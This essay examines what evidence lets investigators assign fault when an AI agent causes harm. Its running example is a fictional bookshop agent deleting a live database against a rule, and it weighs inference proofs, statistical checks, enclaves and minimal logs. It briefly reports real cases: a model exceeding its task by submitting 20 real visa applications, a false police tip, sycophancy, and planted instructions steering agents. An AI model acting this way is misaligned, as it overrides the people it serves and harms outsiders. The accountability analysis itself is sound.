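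Sable's figures allow a better estimate, since Solberg measured it on a sequence of 16,384 tokens, which took 398 seconds. About half of that work was attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so it grows with the square of the length. The rest grows roughly in proportion to the length. A run of 100,000 tokens is 6.1 times as long, which gives:

199 × 6.1 + 199 × 6.1² ≈ 8,600 seconds, or about 2.4 hours

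A 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds, and Solberg puts its cost at 6.4 cents. At that rate the long run would cost about $6. One proof could cover every step of the run, provided that the scaffold never shortened or rewrote earlier text in the conversation. Nobody has shown that Sable can handle a sequence this long, and the leading models are probably much larger than the one Solberg used. Even if the developer's model needed ten times as much work per token, the proof would cost about $60.

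The bookshop's run was short, and if it fitted into 4,096 tokens, the proof would cost less than a postage stamp. Proving one of the July transcripts, at the 5 million tokens assumed earlier, would mean proving 50 stretches of 100,000 tokens, which would take five days of GPU time and cost about $300. Both sums are small compared with the cost of an expert witness. The larger obstacles are the limit on length, the need to serve a whole-number model, and the lack of software that combines FlashProve's secrecy with Sable's coverage.

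The computing time needed for proofs matters more to a company that wants to prove every reply in case one leads to a dispute. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens. A company could avoid most of this computation by publishing its commitment in advance and proving only disputed replies.

### Cheaper statistical checks

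An investigator who only needs good evidence that the named model wrote a text can use a test that takes much less computation. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which a checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the logged input and output. The checker scores how well each logged token fits what the model would have chosen at that position, then combines the scores of many tokens. Because the checker always continues from the logged text, a small rounding difference affects one score and does not make the rest of the run diverge.

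The test is more sensitive if the company also recorded the seed, the number from which its software generated the random choices, because the checker can then work out which token the model should have produced each time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that one such method could tell a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits with near-perfect accuracy within 300 tokens of output. The bookshop's delete command has perhaps 20 tokens, too few to establish much about that line alone, but the test could show whether the agent's writing during the run as a whole came from version 4.2.

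A variant compares the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on computers belonging to many different people and using this method to catch contributors who ran the wrong model. Each contributor's computer saved a compact fingerprint of the activations behind every text, and a trusted computer recalculated the activations and checked them against the fingerprint. The method tolerated differences between GPUs.

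A dishonest company could defeat the comparison by writing any text and running the real model over it to compute matching fingerprints. A match therefore shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. *INTELLECT-2* addressed one form of this trick, in which a smaller model writes the text, by checking how likely each token was under the larger model. Text from a smaller model contains too many tokens that the larger one would rarely pick. This check might not expose a single altered word.

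All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which the developer does not want to hand over. The developer could instead seal the model inside an enclave. The investigator would send in the trace, and only the score would come out. No pilot has yet done this with an incident record, but it should be easier than a full replay because it needs no tools or copied databases.

Another way to make verification faster is to check only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, compared with more than six minutes to generate a proof for the same model with zkLLM. But the provider also has to reveal the weights used in the selected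 steps, so although one check exposes very little of the model, thousands of checks in different places would expose much more.

Song's FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs to keep the selected weights hidden. It leaves the company's ordinary software unchanged, saves intermediate values during the run, and allows for normal rounding. It also covers hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning, which matter to the bookshop. If a fraction s of the calculation is wrong, k random samples catch it with a probability of 1 − (1 − s)^k, so ten samples would catch a half-wrong calculation 99.9% of the time. Song uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, because a dishonest company could retry until it got a lucky selection.

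However, the method is guaranteed to catch only large deviations. At the default setting, a company could replace almost half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving about 6.6-fold. The method may be good enough to catch a provider that serves a cheap model, but someone falsifying an incident record might need to change only the name of a database. Song expressly excludes such small text changes. A hash-chained log protects better against them, provided someone outside the company received the hashes at the time.

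### What a valid proof leaves out

If the developer proved that version 4.2, given lines 1 to 6 of the trace, produced the command in line 9, that would rule out a swapped model and a forged command, but it would not establish that the inputs were true. If faulty software had wrongly reported that bookshop-latest contained only test data, the proof would still be valid, but the model would hardly be to blame. Song lists the truth of tools' replies among the things a proof does not cover.

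This gap is wider for agents than for chatbots. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that earlier proof systems cover only a single use of the model, and that a provider that also runs the agent's tools could invent tool results to steer what the agent does next. In the bookshop's case, the database host's separate log can confirm what the database replied. An agent that used only its developer's own tools would leave no such independent record.

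A proof also doesn't show why the model produced its output. It confirms that billions of multiplications were done correctly, but it doesn't identify the fact in the prompt that changed the decision. To find that fact, the expert still has to change the inputs and run the model again, though the developer could attach a proof to each run.

If the explanation for an incident lies in the model's training, investigators need a different kind of proof. With ZKAudit, the developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the data, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The bookshop's expert might ask how many training examples rewarded the agent for acting without asking the user. The answer would bear on the secret in the change log while revealing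 only a number. However, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and can't detect harmful examples that somebody planted in the data.

Such proofs are still far from practical for the models inside commercial agents. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for one 512-token sample with a 13-billion-weight model. That time covers only parts of the training process and excludes the time needed to commit to the weights. At that rate, covering 10 trillion tokens of training text would take about 80,000 years on the same equipment, so a developer could produce proofs for only a tiny fraction of the text.

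No proof can establish negligence, because negligence depends on what each company knew and what a careful company would have done. A proof can't settle, for example, whether the developer should have tested its agent on similar database names or whether the deployer should have required a confirmation.

### Choosing a method

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must produce lasting evidence without relying on trusted hardware, random sampling for heavy traffic, and enclaves where everyone trusts the chip maker. By that standard, a full proof would suit an incident investigation, which is an occasional audit. But the investigator usually wants to know what the model would have done with different inputs. That requires many runs, which take much less computation in an enclave than with a proof for each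 one.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Who or what the investigator must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | How often does the agent repeat the failure, and does changing one input prevent it? | The normal cost of each run, plus staff time | The developer, to run the right model | Usable now if the developer kept the model |
| Secure enclave | How does the model with this exact hash behave in the agreed test? | GPU enclaves run less than 5% slower; setting up the test takes longer | The chip maker and the machine's host | Pilots, including one with a commercial model |
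| Statistical check | Did the named model probably write this text? | About one extra pass over the text | Whoever runs the trusted copy of the model | In use where the checker has the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Did the committed weights produce this output from this input? | About 40 to 95 times the normal computation | The mathematics and the proof software | Prototypes, with limits on length and a whole-number model |
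| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Did the committed data and training method produce these weights? | Minutes for a few hundred tokens | The same, and the honesty of the data | Early research |

The bookshop's expert would probably begin with supervised replay, since it is cheap and directly tests the effect of the misleading name. If the agent deleted the wrong database in 30 of 100 runs, there would be little reason to suspect a swapped model. If it never did so in 3,000 runs, either the failure was very rare or the developer was running something other than version 4.2, and it would be worth paying for an enclave to find out which.

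## What is the smallest record that would support finding fault?

The bookshop's expert can replay the deletion only if somebody kept the model version, the scaffold and the text that the agent received. Most companies decide for themselves whether to keep these and for how long. Several organisations have proposed lists of what to keep after an incident, which are a useful starting point for working out how little would be enough.

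### Proposed lists of evidence

One list comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026 after the Hugging Face intrusion and had more than 120 members a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 4 August the alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a way for companies to learn from incidents confidentially, without blame or enforcement.

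Axios reports that members would have to disclose incidents in which an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected a problem. They would also report some near misses. After a reportable event, a company would preserve nine categories of evidence, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). Axios and TinyFish together name seven of these, which are prompts, traces, tool calls, agents' identities, permissions, credentials and human approvals, and none of the seven covers weights or training data.

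Under the draft, the company would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. Thirty days is realistic for a factual report, since METR and Redwood Research published theirs 28 days after agreeing on their questions with OpenAI. But Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which would give a company that expects a lawsuit an easy reason to delay.

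SAFE has no force yet. In September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hold many of the most important records, had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. SAFE also might not cover the bookshop's loss, because the agent used valid credentials and exposed no confidential information, so its list of evidence is more useful here than its list of reportable events.

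The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a comparable list. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the requirements. A report must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not described what information a root cause analysis should use.

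Arnold and Llerena approach the problem with twelve questions in three groups. The first group concerns how alarming the incident was, including how hard it was for the company to stop. The second concerns the company's conduct: how it detected the breach, how long it took to act, how soon it told those affected, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The third concerns the remaining dangers, such as whether the harm is continuing and how the company plans to restart its tests.

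The second group matters most for fault, but an agent's trace would cover hardly any of it. Investigators would need monitoring alerts, emails and earlier test results. SAFE's seven named categories mostly describe what the agent did and with what authority, while Arnold and Llerena also want to know what the company knew. A court will usually need both. Because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in the July incident, Arnold and Llerena's list leaves out which party gave the agent its instructions or permissions. That question is the main dispute in the bookshop's case.

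*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, an October 2026 document from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it by planting instructions, so whoever classifies the event must first know what the agent read. The practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, they call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did and an analysis of the root cause.

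### A record for each possible fault

A field belongs in the smallest record if, without it, two explanations that blame different parties would look the same. Faults often occur together, as they did in the bookshop's case, so the record has to test each one separately. Seven possible faults that can each be present or absent have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so an investigator needs at least seven yes-or-no answers to tell them apart. If exactly one of the seven had occurred, three answers could in principle identify it, because three yes-or-no answers have eight combinations.

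| Possible fault | Least record that would confirm or exclude it | Secrecy risk | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | The exact request and anything the user added during the run | Low for the developer; may contain the user's private data | User, deployer, court |
| Deployer's permissions | The credential's limits, who granted them, and which approval covered the action | Low, once someone removes working passwords | Injured party, deployer, court |
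| Tool failure | The command as sent and as received, the tool's reply, and the tool's state before and after | Low | Injured party, tool provider, court |
| Planted instructions from a third party | Everything the agent read before the action, with its source | Low for the developer; high for people whose emails or files the agent read; the attack may still work elsewhere | Investigator; the injured party needs only the planted passage |
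| Scaffold error | The exact text sent to the model, the tool call it returned, the result of each check, and the scaffold's version | Moderate, because it includes the system prompt | Investigator or court expert |
| Model disposition (a tendency to act wrongly on clear inputs) | The full input, the model version and settings, and repeated runs of that version | Low if the developer runs the model; high if the investigator also needs training records | Court expert |
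| Ignored warning | Earlier alerts, complaints and test results about the same failure, with dates and recipients | Varies; often more embarrassing than valuable to a rival | Investigator, court |

Confirming a fault often takes much less evidence than ruling it out. One sentence in an email telling the agent to delete the orders would show that someone had planted an instruction. An expert has to check everything the agent read to rule out a planted instruction.

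The same problem affects the system prompt. The bookshop's lawyer might consider only the rule "Ask before any action that cannot be undone" and miss another, "Do not interrupt the user during routine clean-up". Together, the two rules would give the model conflicting instructions and make the deployer look much more responsible. An expert therefore has to read the whole prompt, even if the bookshop later sees only those two lines.

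An ignored warning is the hardest fault to exclude because the evidence could be in any mailbox or test report. The investigator should choose the search terms and check the results against a second source, such as the deployer's complaints to the developer. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts in July missed most of the relevant activity, though there wasn't any sign of bad faith.

### Removing one field at a time

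The bookshop is invented, but *The AI Act went live two months ago* (slabb, 2026) mentions a coding agent that took out a real company's production database in April 2026. The table below starts with a complete record of the deletion at the bookshop and removes one field at a time.

| Missing field | Explanations that would then look the same |
|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee named bookshop-latest; the agent chose it |
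| Permissions and approvals | A manager approved this deletion; the scaffold let it through on a general permission |
| The text the model received | Someone planted an instruction; the scaffold dropped the rule or mixed up the names; the model disregarded clear information |
| The tool call as the model wrote it | The model named the wrong database; the scaffold changed the name before sending the command |
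| The database host's own log | The host carried out a correct command wrongly; the deployer's log misstates the command |
| Model and scaffold versions | The developer's latest update caused the failure; the deployer's did |
| Times | The approval came before the deletion; someone added it afterwards |
| Earlier warnings | Nobody had reason to expect the failure; a company knew of it and carried on |
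| Chain of thought | The model misunderstood the name; it recognised live orders and deleted them anyway |

Losing the text the model received would make it hardest to find fault, because three explanations would remain, each with a different party at fault (an outside attacker, the deployer or the developer). This fits the TraceElephant results. Most of the text came from the bookshop, the database host and the deployer, so keeping it reveals little about the developer.

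The database host already records the command it receives, but the record also needs the model's own wording, because the scaffold sits between the model and the host. If the model asked to delete bookshop-test and faulty scaffold code substituted the other name, the host's log would look the same as if the model had made the mistake. The model's wording takes up only a few dozen bytes.

With every field present, the bookshop's record excludes some explanations. The host's log matches the command, so the tool worked. The agent read only a system prompt, a request and a list of two databases, none of which contained planted instructions. The model's tool call matches the command the scaffold sent, so the scaffold didn't alter it. The remaining explanations are the vague request, the broad credential, the loose approval check and the model's breach of the rule. A court would still have to divide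 responsibility among the bookshop, the deployer and the developer, but it would know what each had contributed.

That record contains no weights, architecture or training data. At roughly four characters per token, a 4,000-token run takes about 16 kilobytes, compared with about 600 bytes for the three main readings in a car's crash record.

Unlike the other fields in the table, chain of thought can be left out without changing which party is under suspicion, because the two explanations that look the same without it both point to the model. It could still affect the outcome, since a court might treat a model's knowing disregard of live orders as a worse defect than confusion over a name. It can also help an expert choose which replay to try first. It belongs in the evidence investigators read, but a finding against the developer does not always depend on it.

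### Finding the party and explaining the behaviour

Engineers who review an agent's failure want to know what input the model received, why it picked a particular tool and whose authority it acted under, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026). Ordinary records can show the input and the authority, but even the developer may not be able to explain why the model picked that tool.

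In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial might have combined to produce the flattery. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the engineers who made the changes, but could offer only a hypothesis. A user needed much less information to connect the problem to OpenAI, because the behaviour followed an update that only OpenAI could have made.

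Sometimes one ordinary record is enough to show both where the fault lay and why the AI behaved as it did. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A dated record of the prompt before and after that change would answer both questions.

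Anthropic's tests include a case where it is clear who was responsible but not why the model acted as it did. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The instructions, the loading error and the submissions are enough to show that the model went beyond its task. Anthropic had trained the model and was running the test, so no other company was plausibly at fault. Explaining why the model looked for a real form when it could have stopped would require replay, and perhaps its training records.

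The distinction is harder to draw when the alleged fault is a training decision. Suppose the bookshop argues that a careful developer would not have rewarded an agent for finishing tasks without asking questions. To prove that the developer did so, it needs the relevant entry in the change log. It also needs the developer's related tests, but not the full training data or the weights. Engineers who want to prevent another deletion may need much more than a court does.

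### Three levels of access

These results support preserving everything immediately and disclosing it in stages. On the day of an incident, a company cannot know whether the cause was a bad password or a bad training reward, so it should preserve the model version and training records along with the trace. Who may read them is a separate decision. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve.

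The first level is a factual record for the injured party, with a shorter version for the public. The bookshop would receive the employee's request, the commands and their results, the permissions and approvals, the times, the versions, and the rule that applied. It would also receive a hash of each part that the companies withheld. The public version would state what the agent did, what harm followed, and which versions were running, but would leave out the shop's customer data.

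An injured party that is not a customer also needs to know whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face's logs, for example, did not show which model attacked it. GovAI recommends that the rules require more reliable attribution of agents, which would deal with this problem before the rest of the record became relevant.

At the second level, an investigator or court expert would read the complete trace, including the system prompt, any surviving chain of thought, the relevant scaffold code and the earlier warnings. An ordinary protective order should be enough for one trace, but for thousands, the expert should work on a controlled computer and take away only notes and approved quotations. An insurer with many similar claims could spread the cost across them by paying one expert to read their shared system prompt once.

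Training records and model tests make up the third level. An investigator should reach it when the earlier evidence shows three things:

- the model received accurate information and a clear rule;
- its own tool call was the harmful one;
- neither a planted instruction nor a scaffold error explains that call.

The bookshop's case meets all three conditions. Even then, the expert should start with supervised replay, or with a test in an enclave if she distrusts the developer. She should ask for training records only if an important question remains unanswered.

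Investigating incidents one at a time in this order could miss a faulty model. Five hundred similar deletions suggest a defect, even if each one alone may look like the result of an employee's careless request. Suppose agents deleted the wrong database 4 times in a million runs on version 4.1 and 40 times in a million on version 4.2. The update would deserve investigation even if each user had been a little vague. That comparison needs only outcomes, run counts and version numbers, which could all be available at the first level, though the investigator must check that the scaffold and the users' tasks did not change at the same time. A clear pattern should therefore also justify moving to the third level.

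A judge or an independent investigator can decide when an investigation moves from one level to the next, after reading the evidence already available. The developer should not make this decision, since it has the most to lose from the move.

### Objections to a minimum record

If a law lists the minimum evidence companies must keep, they may keep only that, delete the rest and say they complied. TinyFish similarly argues that under SAFE, an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may never count as an incident. Experience with state laws supports the worry. California asks for four items, and GovAI reports that state officials said the July incident did not meet the threshold for reporting even those. A legal minimum should therefore come with a power to ask for more, a regular review of the list, and a rule that complying with the list does not excuse a company from keeping other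 evidence once it knows of an incident. These measures reduce the problem, but companies will still design their logs around the evidence the law requires.

Liability gives companies a reason to log less. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* criticizes SAFE because a claimant's lawyer can demand the records that a company preserves for the industry's benefit. The SAFE draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Hoefer notes that a candid report on what engineers knew could be as valuable to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback", but his company helped write it, and the leading developers outside the alliance have more to lose.

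This objection is strong against voluntary logging but weaker against compulsory logging. If the law requires the company to keep the factual record and lets a court draw conclusions from its absence, deleting it becomes risky. Lawmakers could then protect some of the company's own analysis in return for early reporting, and GovAI recommends pilots of such safe harbours. The protection should not cover the trace or any warnings staff received before the incident, because the bookshop would then lose the evidence of fault as well as the analysis.

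Keeping this record would burden small deployers but barely affect large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them outside the leading companies. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer has no trace of the run, so the deployer's log may be the only record.

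Storage is a small part of that cost if the deployer designs the log sensibly. The scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so saving each input in full repeats the early text many times. A run of n steps that each add m tokens would take up m × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 5.05 million tokens, or about 20 megabytes. Saving each new piece once, with a note of any text the scaffold removed, takes 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes. Keeping 1,000 such runs a day for 180 days would require 3.6 terabytes with the first method and 72 gigabytes with the second. At $20 a month per terabyte, that is about $73 and $1.44 a month.

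The larger expense is the staff time needed to set up the log, protect it and answer requests. Shared software can reduce this. Darinor notes that the harness already handles every input and tool call, so it can record them without new infrastructure. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber has given the alliance a tool that reconstructs the causal chain of an agent's actions, and that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 of its own agent sessions a day. The law could also exempt agents that cannot do much damage, such as one that suggests book titles. An agent that can delete a shop's only copy of its orders still needs a log, however small the firm that runs it.

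Privacy is a harder problem, because the text an agent receives is both the most useful field and the most intrusive. It may include customers' addresses, medical notes or an employee's private messages. Deleting it quickly protects those people but can destroy the evidence before anyone knows there was an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect it until late September. A log kept for 30 days, the default for OpenAI's programming service, would have expired by then.

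Six months would have been long enough in that case and for the visa applications. The customer could hold the full text in encrypted storage while the deployer kept the hashes, so that nobody could read the text without the customer's key or alter it unnoticed. An investigator would then open only the runs connected with the incident. A law firm or clinic might still prefer to keep nothing, and should be free to do so with its own data if it accepts that it may be unable to prove a later claim. Keeping nothing is harder to justify when the agent can harm outsiders, who never agreed to the deletion.

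A redacted record can mislead even if every visible word is true. Suppose the bookshop's record shows "Approval check: passed, under a manager's permission", but the deployer has removed the words showing that this was a standing permission to change databases. A reader would conclude that a manager had approved the deletion and blame the bookshop. If those words were restored, the scaffold's approval check would look faulty.

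If the gap were marked, readers would know that something was missing but not that the missing words reversed the conclusion. Someone independent should therefore read the full entry and state whether any redaction affects who appears to be at fault, much as METR has done for some developers' reports. If one does, the company should have to restore the words or replace them with an accurate summary. Here, "the permission did not mention deletion" would be enough and would reveal nothing about how the scaffold works.
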